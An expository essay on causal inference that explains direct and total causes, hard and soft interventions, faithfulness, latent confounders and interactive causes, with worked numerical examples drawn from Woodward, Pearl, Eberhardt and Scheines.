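# Hard and Soft Interventions as Tests of Direct Causation

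## Direct causes and the test of holding everything else fixed

A direct cause of an outcome is a variable that affects it without acting through any other variable under study. Direct causes are hard to identify from data alone, because two quantities can rise and fall together even if neither affects the other, or if one affects the other only through a third. Experimenters distinguish these cases by intervening, which means changing a variable from outside the system and observing what else changes. A *hard intervention* sets its target's value or distribution and cuts the target off from its usual causes. A *soft intervention* changes how the target depends on its causes without removing their influence. The standard test for a direct cause uses hard interventions to vary the candidate and clamp every other variable except the outcome, holding each at a chosen value regardless of its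 usual causes. Researchers now apply the same distinctions to artificial neural networks, intervening on internal components to learn which of them produce a behaviour.

The test rests on the idea that we can change an effect by changing its cause. The philosopher James Woodward illustrates this with a barometer in *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective*. Falling air pressure lowers the reading and brings on a storm, so the reading predicts the storm fairly well, but pushing the needle down by hand does not make a storm more likely. In symbols, P(storm | reading = low) differs from P(storm), while P(storm | do(reading = low)) equals P(storm), where *do* marks a value that an intervention has set.

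### Graphs, equations and two assumptions

A causal graph shows each variable as a point and each direct cause as an arrow. The variables with arrows into z are the *parents* of z, and everything downstream of z is a *descendant* of z. Structural equations add the quantities that the arrows leave out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example:

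- gas level = gas connected × knob setting
- flame = gas level × igniter
- doneness of the meat = flame × meat on the grill

In each of these equations, the quantities on the right produce the one on the left. With the gas connected, the igniter pressed, the meat on and the knob at 3, the flame burns at 3 and the meat comes out well done. To model an intervention that sets the flame to 1, we replace the flame equation with "flame = 1". The meat then comes out rare, but the gas level stays at 3 because the change travels only along the arrows that leave the flame.

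Most real systems are noisy, so causal models usually attach probabilities to the arrows. The *Markov condition* connects the probabilities to the graph: each variable is independent of its non-descendants, given its parents. Given the air pressure, for instance, the barometer reading carries no further information about the storm. Eberhardt and Scheines, in *Interventions and Causal Inference*, write the condition as a product of factors. In their drug trial, age influences both who takes the treatment and how patients fare, and the treatment may influence the outcome too:

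P(age, treatment, outcome) = P(age) × P(treatment | age) × P(outcome | age, treatment)

A hard intervention replaces exactly one factor. If a coin decides who gets the drug, P(treatment | coin) replaces P(treatment | age), and the other factors stay the same.

If nobody had recorded the patients' ages, age would have been a *latent confounder*, an unobserved common cause of two observed variables. A latent confounder correlates the two variables even if neither affects the other, whereas an unobserved influence on a single variable is only noise. Frederick Eberhardt's *Direct Cause* gives the example of wine and heart disease, whose correlation may come from socio-economic status.

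The second assumption, *faithfulness*, is the converse of the Markov condition. It holds when every statistical independence follows from the causal graph rather than from a coincidence of parameters. A drug that helped patients by one route and harmed them equally by another would violate it.

### Total causes and direct causes

The birth-control pill is the standard example of a drug that affects one outcome by two routes. The pill may promote thrombosis (blood clots) directly. It also prevents pregnancy, which itself promotes thrombosis, and so lowers the risk by that route. Whether the pill causes thrombosis depends on which of two notions of cause is meant.

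A variable x is a *total cause* of z if some intervention on x alone changes z. The size of that change is the *total effect*, which an ordinary randomised trial measures. If the effects along the two routes from the pill to thrombosis cancelled out exactly, the pill would not be a total cause of thrombosis.

The pill would still be a direct cause under the definition in Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003). A variable x is a direct cause of z with respect to a set of variables V if and only if some possible intervention on x changes z, or the probability distribution of z, while further interventions hold every other member of V fixed at some value. Fixing who is pregnant stops the pill from affecting pregnancy, so the pill's own effect on the blood shows up.

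The definition includes "with respect to V" because whether x is a direct cause of z depends on which variables are in the set. Relative to {x, z}, x may be a direct cause of z, but adding y may show that x affects z only through y (x → y → z). Without this relativity, nobody could call anything a direct cause before listing every intermediate step in nature. The "at some value" requirement is deliberately weak so that the definition includes causes such as a full petrol tank, which starts a car only if the battery has charge.

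The total effect is what people actually experience, but the direct effect can be more stable across populations. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2013) argues that the pill's direct effect is a stable biological fact, while its total effect varies with marital status and whatever else influences a woman's chance of pregnancy. A total effect measured in one population may therefore not hold in another. Direct effects also matter in discrimination suits, where the court wants to know whether the employer would have acted the same had the employee been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". Race may well have affected the employee's qualifications through schooling, but the suit is not about that effect.

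### The clamping test, step by step

An experimenter could run this test on one of Pearl's examples, in which a drug for a disease gives patients headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease. Let x be the drug, y the aspirin and z recovery.

Suppose first that doctors prescribe as they please. Younger patients may get the drug more often, and may recover more often anyway. The raw difference in recovery between patients with and without the drug then mixes the effect of age with the effects of the aspirin and the drug.

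Randomising the drug stops age from influencing who gets it. A coin toss decides instead, so the two groups differ only by chance in age and in everything else that used to influence prescribing. The experimenter doesn't need to know what those influences were, which Eberhardt counts among the chief advantages of hard interventions. Eberhardt and Scheines add that randomisation settles the direction of causation, since recovery cannot influence the coin toss. But the trial still measures only the drug's total effect, including any effect through aspirin.

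To remove the indirect route, the experimenter gives everybody the same dose of aspirin, say two tablets a day, whether or not they have a headache. This removes every arrow into the aspirin, including the one from the drug and any from a latent confounder. If the treated patients still recover at a different rate, the difference cannot have come through the aspirin, and the drug is a direct cause of recovery relative to these three variables. If they recover at the same rate, the experimenter has to try other aspirin doses, because Woodward's definition requires a difference at at least one dose.

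Age still affects recovery, but under the two interventions it no longer affects the drug or the aspirin, so it is one more source of noise in z.

Comparing patients who happen to take the same amount of aspirin, instead of clamping the dose, can give badly misleading results. Among patients on two tablets a day, the treated ones often take them for headaches caused by the drug, while the untreated ones must have another reason, perhaps chronic pain. If chronic pain slows recovery, the treated patients will do better than the untreated patients on the same dose, even if the drug has no effect on the disease. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal models describes the general pattern, in which two independent causes of a common effect become dependent among cases where the effect has a given value. A clamp avoids this problem because patients' reasons for taking aspirin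 no longer affect the dose.

Fixing a variable and randomising it are both hard interventions, and either one cuts the variable off from its causes. Fixing the aspirin at two tablets shows the drug's effect only at that dose. If the experimenter instead draws each patient's dose at random, independently of the coin that assigns the drug, she can group the patients by dose afterwards, and each group amounts to an experiment with the aspirin fixed at that dose. Randomising therefore contains all the fixed experiments, as Eberhardt notes, but with fewer patients in each. The experimenter does have to separate the groups, because a drug that helps at one dose of aspirin and harms at another can look inert in the pooled figures. Fixing the candidate cause itself at a single value would be useless, since the test compares at least two values.

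The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* sets out Woodward's conditions for an assignment of the drug to count as an intervention. The assignment must determine x completely, overriding x's usual causes. It must not affect z by a route that bypasses x. This condition fails if a patient gets better because someone has handed her a pill, whatever is in it. Nothing that affects z by a route that bypasses x may influence the assignment, which rules out a doctor giving the drug to the patients who look strongest. Finally, the assignment must leave the other causes of z unchanged, except those on the path from x to z.

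### The controlled direct effect

The definition of a direct cause gives a yes or a no. The *controlled direct effect* gives a size. For a change in the candidate from x₀ to x₁, with the other variables clamped at y, the average controlled direct effect is

CDE(y) = E[z | do(x = x₁, y)] − E[z | do(x = x₀, y)]

where E stands for the average over the population. Pearl shows that experiments can estimate this quantity when the experimenter randomises both x and y. He also defines the same difference for a single individual. The average can be zero when the individual effects are not, for example if the drug helps half of the patients and harms the other half equally.

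In a linear system, the controlled direct effect of x on z equals the coefficient on the arrow from x to z, whatever values the other variables are clamped at. In a nonlinear system those values generally do matter, so the experimenter should choose them to suit the practical question. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin if and only if he gets a drug, which works for him only when combined with aspirin. If the experimenter clamps his aspirin at zero, the drug does nothing, but with aspirin clamped at a working dose, the drug cures him.

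Pearl also defines a *natural direct effect*, which holds each patient's aspirin at the level he would have taken without the drug. This patient would have taken none, and his natural direct effect is zero. A doctor deciding whether to recommend aspirin alongside the drug needs the controlled effects, with aspirin and without. A manufacturer hoping to eliminate the headaches needs the natural effect, because its future customers will take aspirin for their own reasons or not at all. The natural effect is much harder to estimate, since doing so generally requires observing the same patient both with and without the drug.

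Holding other variables fixed cannot isolate the indirect effect of x on z, because it never blocks the direct arrow from x to z. In linear systems, one can find the indirect effect by subtracting the direct effect from the total effect.

### When two routes cancel

In a system with two equations, y = 2x and z = 3y + x, raising x by 1 raises y by 2. The rise in y adds 6 to z, and x adds another 1 directly, so the total effect of x on z is 7. Clamping y at 4 replaces the equation y = 2x with y = 4, so z = 12 + x, and raising x by 1 raises z by 1. The effect is also 1 when y is clamped at 10, where z = 30 + x. The direct effect is therefore 1, and the indirect effect is 7 − 1 = 6, which is the product of the coefficients 2 and 3 along the indirect route.

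Now suppose one term changes, so that z = 3y − 6x. With y free, z = 6x − 6x = 0 for every value of x, so the total effect is zero. An experimenter who varied x alone would conclude that x had nothing to do with z. With y clamped at 4, z = 12 − 6x, so the direct effect is −6.

| x | z = 3y + x, y free | z = 3y + x, y clamped at 4 | z = 3y − 6x, y free | z = 3y − 6x, y clamped at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
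| 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 1 | 7 | 13 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 14 | 14 | 0 | 0 |

Watching the first system without touching it would not have revealed the direct effect of 1 either. Since y always equals 2x, the equations z = 3y + x and z = 7x fit the data equally well. Noise does not by itself cure this, as a derivation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulability makes plain. Let y = 2x + U and z = x + 3y + V, where U and V are noise. Substituting the first equation into the second gives z = 7x + W, with W = 3U + V, and this version has exactly the same correlations among x, y and z. The two versions part ways only over what happens when somebody sets y: in the original, z moves by 3 for each unit of y, and in the rewritten version it does not move. (U and W are correlated, which amounts to a latent confounder of y and z. An investigator who could rule out such a confounder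 could rule out the rewritten version as well.)

The system with z = 3y − 6x violates faithfulness. When noise U is added to y and V to z, z equals 3U + V. If the noise is independent of x, then x and z are statistically independent, even though two causal routes connect them. This independence results from the coefficients, because −6 happens to be minus the product of 2 and 3, and the graph does not imply it.

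Cancellation does not need linear equations. Eberhardt constructs a case with variables that take only the values 0 and 1 (he calls them a, b and c; here they are x, y and z). The chance that y = 1 is 0.6875 when x = 1 and 0.2188 when x = 0. The chance that z = 1 depends on both:

| | y = 1 | y = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| x = 0 | 0.20 | 0.84 |

Setting x to 1 makes z more likely at either value of y. It also makes y more likely, and y makes z less likely. When y is not clamped, the chance that z = 1 is 0.6875 × 0.60 + 0.3125 × 0.92 = 0.70 when x = 1, and 0.2188 × 0.20 + 0.7812 × 0.84 = 0.70 when x = 0, so the total effect of x on z is zero. The direct effect is 0.40 with y clamped at 1 and 0.08 with y clamped at 0, so the controlled direct effect can vary with the clamped value.

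Someone who only observed such a system and assumed faithfulness would find x and z independent overall but dependent given y, and would wrongly infer the graph x → y ← z. A single intervention on y would reveal the error, because it changes z in the true graph but would not in the inferred one, where z is a cause of y. If y is unobserved, this test is unavailable, and Eberhardt points out that even hard interventions on x and z will then fail to show the connection between them.

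Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines proved that, for linear systems, the set of coefficients that violate faithfulness has measure zero. Roughly speaking, coefficients drawn at random from a continuous range have no chance of cancelling exactly. Still, exact cancellation is possible, so the entry on causal models treats faithfulness not as a truth about causation but as a methodological rule for preferring a graph that implies the observed independence to one that merely permits it.

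The theorem assumes that coefficients are drawn at random, but those in natural and engineered systems are not. In *Metaphysics of Causation*, Max Kistler describes a computer whose calculations both heat it up and switch on its cooler. A good enough cooler offsets the heat exactly because somebody designed it to. Eberhardt also thinks violations may be more plausible in systems with feedback than the theorem suggests. Deterministic systems violate faithfulness trivially. In the noiseless example, x determines y, so y and z are independent given x despite the arrow between them. And with a finite sample, a near-cancellation looks much like an exact one. Faithfulness seems a reasonable assumption for someone with only observational data, but an experimenter who can clamp y does not need it for routes through y.

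### What "possible" means, and whether the definition is circular

Woodward's definition requires only a *possible* intervention. If "possible" meant "physically possible", the definition might wrongly imply that the Moon's gravity does not cause the tides. Nobody can move the Moon, and any physical process that did move it, such as the approach of another massive body, might well pull on the oceans too, in which case it would not be an intervention on the Moon alone.

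Woodward answers that the intervention need not be feasible, or even consistent with the laws of nature. It is enough that we can use a well-grounded theory to work out what would happen if it took place, as we can with Newtonian mechanics for the Moon. An intervention is impossible in this sense only when the idea of it is incoherent. The entry on manipulability gives the example of a variable "animal" with the values lizard, kitten and raven. We have no idea what it would mean to change a raven into a kitten and leave it the same creature, so being a raven does not count as a cause of anything.

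Some statisticians, including Paul Holland and Donald Rubin, have raised the same doubt about race and gender. This creates a difficulty for the discrimination suits, which depend on the direct effect of those variables. One response is to replace the unmanipulable variable with a manipulable one. In the hiring case, the replacement could be what the employer learns about the applicant's race, which an experimenter can change by altering the application.

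Another option is to drop the requirement that interventions be possible and treat an intervention as a mathematical operation that replaces one equation with another, without specifying how the change comes about. This handles the Moon example easily. But it also makes being a raven a cause of having black feathers, and it tends to count any law connecting two quantities as causal, including in cases in physics where most physicists deny causation. Kistler doubts that interventions of the required kind are always available even in principle, and concludes that Woodward's conditions, even if they suffice for causation, are not necessary for it. The choice matters less for someone planning an actual experiment, because she can carry out the interventions involved.

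The charge of circularity is more serious. An intervention is itself a cause, because it makes x take a value, so the definition of causation seems to contain what it defines. Peter Menzies and Huw Price tried to avoid this by starting from free human action, which they thought people know from experience before they have any general concept of a cause. But free action is the wrong starting point, because an experimenter who reads the air pressure and then freely sets the barometer to match will find that her settings predict storms well. To exclude this case, the definition must require that the settings be independent of the pressure, whether or not she chooses them freely.

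Woodward accepts that his definition does not reduce causation to something else. He argues that this circularity is harmless, because testing whether x causes z requires causal knowledge only about other pairs of variables. The experimenter must know that the coin determines who gets the drug, that it does not affect recovery except through the drug, and that nothing influencing the coin also affects recovery by a path that bypasses the drug. She need not already know whether the drug affects recovery, and if she did need to, it would be hard to see how anyone could learn from an experiment.

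The objection goes further for direct causes. Eberhardt and Scheines observe that an intervention must *directly* influence only its target, which is difficult to explain without already having the notion of direct causation. The same reply seems to work here, since the directness in question is between the coin and the drug, not between the drug and recovery. Still, someone with no causal beliefs could not use the definition to acquire a first one.

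Woodward also argues that a definition that conflicts with its rivals cannot be empty. In the bacterium *E. coli*, lactose interferes with an agent that would otherwise prevent production of the enzyme that digests lactose. No energy or force passes from the lactose to the enzyme, so theories on which causation is a continuous physical process imply that lactose does not cause the enzyme's production. On Woodward's account it does, because adding or removing lactose changes whether the cell makes the enzyme. Biologists also seem to describe lactose as a cause.

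## Soft interventions and what they can reveal

The clamping test requires complete control of the variables it manipulates, and experimenters often have much less. They may be able to push a variable up or down while its usual causes still influence it. Eberhardt and Scheines illustrate the difference with the effect of income on health, where socio-economic status influences both.

In a hard intervention on income, a researcher would assign each person an income at random. That would be enormously expensive, and it would be unethical because some people would get less than they need to live on. In a soft intervention, she could add $10,000 a year to the incomes of randomly chosen people. Education and family background would still influence what everyone earned.

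### The two definitions and their many names

Both definitions treat the intervention as an extra variable I, which is either on or off. Nothing in the system causes I, and I directly causes the target X and nothing else. While I is off, X behaves as usual. Switching I on replaces only the factor for X:

- hard: P(X | parents) becomes P(X | I)
- soft: P(X | parents) becomes P(X | parents, I)

A soft intervention keeps the arrows into X but must change the probabilities of X given its causes. In the income example, P(income | status) becomes P(income | status, bonus). When X has only two values, the experimenter can't add an amount to it, but she can swap the probabilities. If X = 1 had probability 0.8 under high status and 0.2 under low status, she changes these to 0.2 and 0.8, and X depends on status as much as before.

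The definition of a soft intervention is broad enough to include both a flat bonus and a 20% raise, and it doesn't specify when two soft interventions count as the same one.

Hard interventions are also called "structural", "surgical", "ideal" or "independent", and Pearl calls them "atomic" when they force one particular value. Waldorp, Kossakowski and van der Maas (2021), in *Perturbation graphs, invariant prediction and causal relations in psychology*, also mention "intervention by replacement". Soft interventions are also called "parametric", "conditional" or "dependent". A *shift intervention* is a soft intervention that adds an amount to the variable, as the bonus does and as a steering vector does to a neural network's activations. Other soft interventions change the variance.

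"Mechanism change" is usually a wider term, covering any change in how a variable depends on its parents, including one that removes this dependence. Zhou, Elahi and Kocaoglu (2025), in *Characterization and Learning of Causal Graphs from Hard Interventions*, note that a hard intervention can count as a special case of a soft one in this sense. Eberhardt and Scheines place hard and soft interventions at opposite ends of a continuum, and a soft intervention in their sense always leaves the parents some influence. The rest of this section follows Eberhardt and Scheines's usage.

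### When only soft interventions are available

Cost and ethics rule out many hard interventions. The philosopher John Campbell argued in 2006 that they are impossible for mental states. As Eberhardt and Scheines report the argument, an experimenter can make someone believe something, but the new belief will still depend on the person's earlier beliefs and experiences. If she somehow made it independent of all of them, it would be doubtful that the believer was still the same person.

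The dependence on earlier beliefs looks like a practical limit, and Woodward's definition of a direct cause requires only an intervention that is possible in a very generous sense. The argument's objection about identity is more serious, because it resembles the case of turning a raven into a kitten. I find this objection less convincing for a single trivial belief than for a deeply held one, since people acquire trivial beliefs all the time and remain the same people.

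Psychologists can do a lot with soft interventions. Waldorp and colleagues analyse a study of attitudes to eating meat, in which researchers measured a set of attitudes, presented a hypothetical scenario aimed at one of them, and measured the whole set again. One scenario described the carbon emissions of the meat and dairy industry. Such a scenario may change a reader's opinion, but the resulting opinion surely still depends on what else the reader thinks. In a perception experiment, however, the experimenter alone sets the contrast level of an image.

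They also count a study in which patients choose their own treatment as a soft intervention. But under the definition above, a patient's choice cannot be the variable I, because it has causes, such as how ill the patient feels. An offer of treatment could be I, if nothing that affects the patients' health also influences who gets the offer.

### How many experiments it takes

Passive data usually leave some arrows without a direction. The graphs x → y → z, x ← y → z and x ← y ← z all imply that x and z are independent given y, and imply no other independence. Interventions shrink the *equivalence class*, which is the set of graphs that the available data cannot tell apart. Ghassami, Salehkaleybar and Kiyavash (2019) use these three graphs to illustrate such a class in *Interventional Experiment Design for Causal Structure Learning*.

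A hard intervention on the wrong variable may rule out very few candidate causal structures. Suppose that A and B both cause C, and that A also causes B. An experimenter who randomises C cuts both arrows into it, so she sees only an association between A and B. She would see the same result if C had no connection to either. A second experiment that randomises A would settle this, because A and C would then be correlated only if A affects C.

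Eberhardt and Scheines work out how many experiments a researcher might need, in the worst case, for N variables. They assume that there are no latent confounders or feedback loops, and that the Markov condition and faithfulness hold. They also assume that each experiment returns the true independences, as if the sample were infinite.

| | One target per experiment | Several targets at once |
|---|---|---|
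| Hard | N − 1 | log₂(N) + 1 |
| Soft | N − 1 | 1 |

For 16 variables, that means 15 experiments with one target each, against 5 hard experiments or a single soft one with several targets.

If each experiment targets one variable, N − 2 experiments would leave two variables without an intervention. If an arrow joins those two, its direction may remain unknown, whether the interventions are hard or soft. The result for hard interventions, as Ghassami and colleagues state it, requires N to be greater than 2. With two variables, an experimenter who randomises x and finds it independent of z cannot tell whether z causes x or there is no arrow between them. A soft intervention on x preserves any arrow from z to x, so she can detect it.

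The logarithm comes from labelling the variables in binary. With eight variables, each gets a three-digit label from 000 to 111. There is one experiment per digit, which randomises the four variables that have a 1 in that position. Any two labels differ in at least one digit, so for every pair, some experiment randomises one variable and leaves the other free. If the two are linked, that experiment gives the direction. A round of passive observation identifies the linked pairs, bringing the total to four rounds. Each experiment randomises half the variables at once, which Ghassami and colleagues point out may be infeasible. They instead ask how many arrows an experimenter can orient with a fixed number of single-variable interventions.

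Hard interventions that randomise both x and z remove any arrow between them, so an experimenter who randomises every variable at once cannot learn how the variables are connected. Soft interventions leave every arrow in place, so she can perform N − 1 of them at once on N variables and still learn the connections.

### The collider test

A *collider* is a variable with arrows coming in from two others, and it is *unshielded* if no arrow joins those two. We can detect an unshielded collider in data because, as in the aspirin example, its two causes are independent until we condition on it. Soft interventions let an experimenter create unshielded colliders. If she intervenes softly on X, and Y also causes X, then X is an unshielded collider, because no arrow joins the intervention and Y.

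In the income example, a coin decides who gets the bonus, so the coin is independent of status. Among people with a total income of $50,000, those who got the bonus would otherwise have earned $40,000, so on average they have lower status than the others. The coin and status are therefore dependent given income, which shows that status causes income. If income caused status instead, the bonus would raise status, and the coin would be independent of status among people with equal incomes.

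Eberhardt and Scheines apply the test to three variables in which A causes C, and both A and C cause B. The experimenter intervenes softly on A and B, using an independent randomiser for each. Some numbers make this easier to follow. Let

- A = I_A + noise
- C = 2A + noise
- B = A + C + I_B + noise

where the two interventions and the three noise terms are all independent and normally distributed with variance 1. (Here each intervention adds a random amount rather than a fixed bonus.) Every pair among A, B and C remains dependent whatever we condition on, so all three pairs are linked. The directions come from covariances with the interventions:

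| Pair | Covariance | Covariance after conditioning | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| I_B and A | 0 | −0.29 given B | A → B |
| I_B and C | 0 | −0.62 given B | C → B |
| I_A and C | 2 | 0 given A | A → C |

A and C each form a collider with I_B at B, so both arrows point into B. I_A and C are dependent, but conditioning on A makes them independent, so A is not a collider between them and the link between A and C must point away from A. One experiment therefore gives all three directions without any intervention on C.

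Hard interventions can also pass a version of this test. If the experimenter randomises X for some subjects and leaves the rest alone, she can learn from the untouched subjects that X and Y are linked, and from the randomised subjects which way the link runs. But if every subject gets a randomised X, as in a trial that compares two drugs, the randomisation removes every arrow into X, so the experiment can't detect one. Soft interventions work even when every subject receives one, as long as the amount varies between subjects.

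I think part of the gap between log₂(N) + 1 and 1 comes from how we count experiments. In the count for hard interventions, each experiment randomises the same targets for every subject. Suppose instead that we flipped a separate coin for each subject and each variable to decide whether to randomise that variable. Some subjects would then have only A randomised and others only B, so a large enough "single" experiment would contain all the separate ones. Soft interventions still have a practical advantage because they don't need this mixture.

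### Telling direct causes from indirect ones

When a soft intervention on A changes B, A is a cause of B, but perhaps only through C. Biologists face this problem when they perturb one gene at a time and record which others respond. The resulting *perturbation graph* correctly shows which genes affect which, but it doesn't distinguish direct effects from indirect ones. A common next step is *transitive reduction*, which deletes an arrow if a longer chain of arrows connects its two ends. Waldorp and colleagues show that this does not in general recover the true graph. In the three-variable example, it would delete A → B because A also reaches B through C. It can make the same mistake with any direct cause that also acts through an intermediate.

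They recommend *invariant causal prediction* instead. The distribution of B given all of its direct causes should be the same whether the researcher perturbs A, perturbs C or only observes, as long as she does not perturb B itself. If C were the only direct cause, perturbing A would not affect P(B | C). In the example, perturbing A changes P(B | C) because A also affects B directly, but it leaves P(B | A, C) unchanged. Soft interventions can therefore identify direct causes without clamping, by conditioning on the intermediate variable. However, conditioning and clamping no longer give the same result when there is a latent confounder.

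### Larger samples and latent confounders

Even without confounders, soft interventions require a larger sample than hard interventions to reach the same statistical power. Eberhardt and Scheines point out that soft interventions require more independence tests, with more variables to condition on in each. With ten variables there are 45 pairs, and each pair has 256 possible conditioning sets among the other eight variables, so an exhaustive search would take 11,520 tests. If all the variables are binary, conditioning on eight of them splits the sample into 256 groups, so a study of 10,000 people would have about 39 in each. Practical algorithms skip many of these tests, but researchers still need the larger sample.

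The more serious drawback is that latent confounders can still influence the target of a soft intervention. In two graphs from the same paper, A causes C, C causes B, and each pair among A, B and C has its own unobserved common cause. Only one of the graphs also has the direct arrow A → B. Soft interventions on all three variables produce the same pattern of independences in both graphs, as confirmed by a computer check of a huge number of conditioning sets.

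Raising A changes B through C in both graphs. Comparing people with the same value of C is misleading, just as comparing patients on the same dose of aspirin was. Those whose A was raised must have had something else holding C down, and this may be the unobserved variable that also influences B. The intervention on A is therefore associated with B at a given value of C whether or not there is a direct arrow, a problem that clamping C avoids.

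A single unobserved confounder can prevent a soft intervention from showing whether one variable directly causes another. Zhou and colleagues give two causal graphs in which x → y → z and an unobserved variable causes both y and z, but only one graph has the arrow x → z. A hard intervention on y distinguishes the graphs, but a soft one does not.

Soft interventions can sometimes work despite confounding, however. If the arrow in doubt is C → B rather than A → B, the experimenter can find it even with a confounder for every pair, by softly intervening on C and observing B, because there is no intermediate variable between them. The simplest case has two variables, X → Y, with an unobserved common cause. Eberhardt and Scheines intervene softly on both variables. If there were no arrow, the intervention on X would not be associated with Y. If Y caused X, the intervention on Y would be associated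 with X. Both interventions are necessary because, with only the one on X, the experimenter could not tell Y → X from no arrow, since the confounder by itself makes X a collider.

Economists have long used the same idea, which they call *instrumental variables*. An instrument changes the supposed cause, affects the outcome only through that cause, and is independent of whatever confounds the two. The coin that decides who gets $10,000 meets all three conditions, provided that winning the money improves health only by raising income. Suppose the bonus raises the average health score by 2 points. If the relation is linear, each extra $1,000 raises the score by 0.2 points, and this estimate doesn't require measuring socio-economic status. Simply comparing rich and poor people might have suggested 0.5 points. The main difference is that economists generally assume they know which variable could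 cause which, so they use the instrument only to learn whether the effect exists and how large it is. In the two-variable case above, the soft interventions also establish the direction.

### Equivalence classes under hard and soft interventions

Two graphs are equivalent relative to a set of experiments if they imply the same independences within each experiment and agree on which distributions stay the same across experiments. When there are no latent confounders, the same graphical criterion covers hard and soft interventions, according to work from 2018 that Zhou and colleagues cite. This is compatible with the table of experiment counts because one switch here turns on all the targets of an experiment together, while Eberhardt and Scheines gave each target its own switch.

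Zhou and colleagues worked out the equivalence criterion for hard interventions with latent confounders allowed, which they believe nobody had done before, and compared the sizes of the equivalence classes under hard and soft interventions. Four variables have 34,752 possible graphs, counting every way of adding confounders between pairs. The team drew 30 of these at random, chose two experiments for each, with one target or none per experiment, and counted how many graphs remained equivalent to the true one. The average was 677 for hard interventions and 1,219 for soft ones. These averages are rough because class sizes vary so much from graph to graph.

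The more confounding there is, the more a hard intervention helps. For graphs with five variables, they estimated the chance that another random graph would be indistinguishable from the true one:

| Share of pairs with a latent confounder | Hard | Soft |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 2.8% | 6.1% |
| 90% | 3.4% | 9.3% |

The estimates have an error of about one percentage point, so the gap in the top row could be noise, but the gap in the bottom row is much too large to be noise. All of these figures describe what a researcher could learn with unlimited data.

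When confounders are present, hard interventions can reveal less than soft ones. Zhou and colleagues describe a case with two variables, x and z, and three sources of data: passive observation, a hard experiment on z, and a hard experiment on x and z together. Suppose x causes z in one graph, while in another an unobserved variable causes both. The passive data show an association between x and z in either case. Both experiments cut every arrow into z, including any from x, so x and z become independent in both graphs.

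Soft interventions on the same targets separate the two graphs easily. The experiment on both variables differs from the experiment on z alone only in the push on x, so the distribution of z changes between them if x causes z and stays the same if the association comes entirely from the confounder. Hard interventions could also separate the graphs with a further experiment on x alone, but experimenters can't always choose their targets. The same paper gives another example, with four variables and no passive data, in which hard interventions cut the links from every latent confounder and so cannot show which pairs the confounders connected. The paper suggests that a mixture of hard and soft interventions may work better than either type alone.

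### The assumptions that matter

Latent confounding favours hard interventions, but other assumptions can matter just as much. The results above use only independences and changes in distributions, without assuming any form for the equations. If the researcher knows that the system is linear, soft interventions can reveal much more.

If we add a confounder to every pair of variables in the system y = 2x, z = 3y + x from the previous section, raising x by 1 still raises y by 2 and z by 7 on average, because the intervention is independent of the confounders. Raising y by 1 raises z by 3. The direct effect of x on z is therefore 7 − 2 × 3 = 1, the same result that clamping y would give. With z = 3y − 6x, where the two routes cancel, the subtraction gives 0 − 2 × 3 = −6. Soft interventions can therefore separate the pair of graphs that independence tests alone could not, but the subtraction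 relies on the system being linear.

Eberhardt and Scheines think it matters even more that nothing in the system causes the intervention. Otherwise the collider test doesn't work, because the intervention might be associated with Y even without conditioning on X. They conclude that neither hard nor soft interventions are stronger in general.

Randomisation ensures this independence only among the people in the study, and even then the collider test can give a wrong result. *When Selection Meets Intervention* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which blood glucose and hearing are unrelated in the general population, and each is scored between 1 and 2. A trial enrols only Alzheimer's patients, defined here as people whose two scores add up to at least 3. A drug then lowers glucose by 0.5 in a random half of them.

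The drug does not affect hearing, so treatment and hearing are independent. But they become dependent given glucose. Among patients whose glucose is now 1.25, an untreated patient must have a hearing score of at least 1.75 to be in the trial. A treated patient had a glucose score of 1.75 on enrolment, so his hearing score could be as low as 1.25. This pattern indicates a collider, and a standard algorithm would conclude that hearing affects blood glucose. Assigning glucose levels outright leads to the same mistake when the researcher pools the treated patients with the controls. Luo and colleagues correct it by adding each patient's glucose level before treatment to the graph as a separate variable, because that level determined who entered the trial.

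## Causes that act only in some contexts

Even a well-run experiment can miss a cause if the experimenter chooses the wrong conditions. Eberhardt gives the example of a car that needs both petrol and a charged battery to start. If an experimenter keeps the battery dead while she fills or empties the tank, the engine never starts, and she might conclude that petrol has no effect. If she keeps the battery charged instead, the engine starts whenever the tank is full.

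Petrol is an *interactive cause*, meaning that its effect depends on the values of other causes and may vanish or reverse at some of those values. The gas grill has several interactive causes because its equations multiply their terms. For example, turning the knob does nothing until somebody connects the gas. In neural networks, one component can also act as a gate for another.

### Why the definition asks only for "some value"

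Interactive causes qualify as direct causes because Woodward's definition requires only that changing x changes z at *some* setting of the other variables. The obvious alternatives are worse. If x had to make a difference at every setting, petrol would not count as a cause of a car starting, because it makes no difference when the battery is dead. If x had to make a difference at the battery's actual setting, petrol would stop being a cause whenever the battery went flat. If the definition used an average over all cars, the answer would depend on how many batteries were dead.

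If w stands for a complete setting of all the other variables, the definition requires that

for some x₀, x₁ and w: P(z | do(x₁, w)) ≠ P(z | do(x₀, w))

An experimenter can confirm a claim of this form by finding one setting of the other variables at which z changes, but to refute it must find no change at any setting. Ten other variables with two values each have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 settings, and ten drugs at five doses each have nearly 9.8 million. The definition of a direct cause doesn't specify which of these settings to try.

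Woodward notes that anyone who wants to control an outcome needs to know which interventions will change it, how, and under what background circumstances.

Holding the other variables at their actual values is often a sensible way to start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a gunman who kills a victim while a second gunman stands ready to shoot if the first does not. If the first had not fired, the victim would have died anyway. But if we hold fixed the fact that the second gunman did not shoot, the death depends on the first gunman's shot. The entry notes that this strategy doesn't handle every such case.

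Some settings may be impossible even in principle, and the definition is ambiguous about them. It requires a possible intervention on x that changes z "when" the other variables are fixed, and Baumgartner shows in *The Logical Form of Interventionism* that what counts as a direct cause depends on how we read "when". If it means "and", x is a direct cause only if the other variables can be fixed and z changes while they are. If it means "if", x counts as a direct cause whenever the others cannot be fixed, because a conditional with an impossible condition is trivially true. On another reading, the "if" also covers the intervention on x, which would make every variable a cause of itself.

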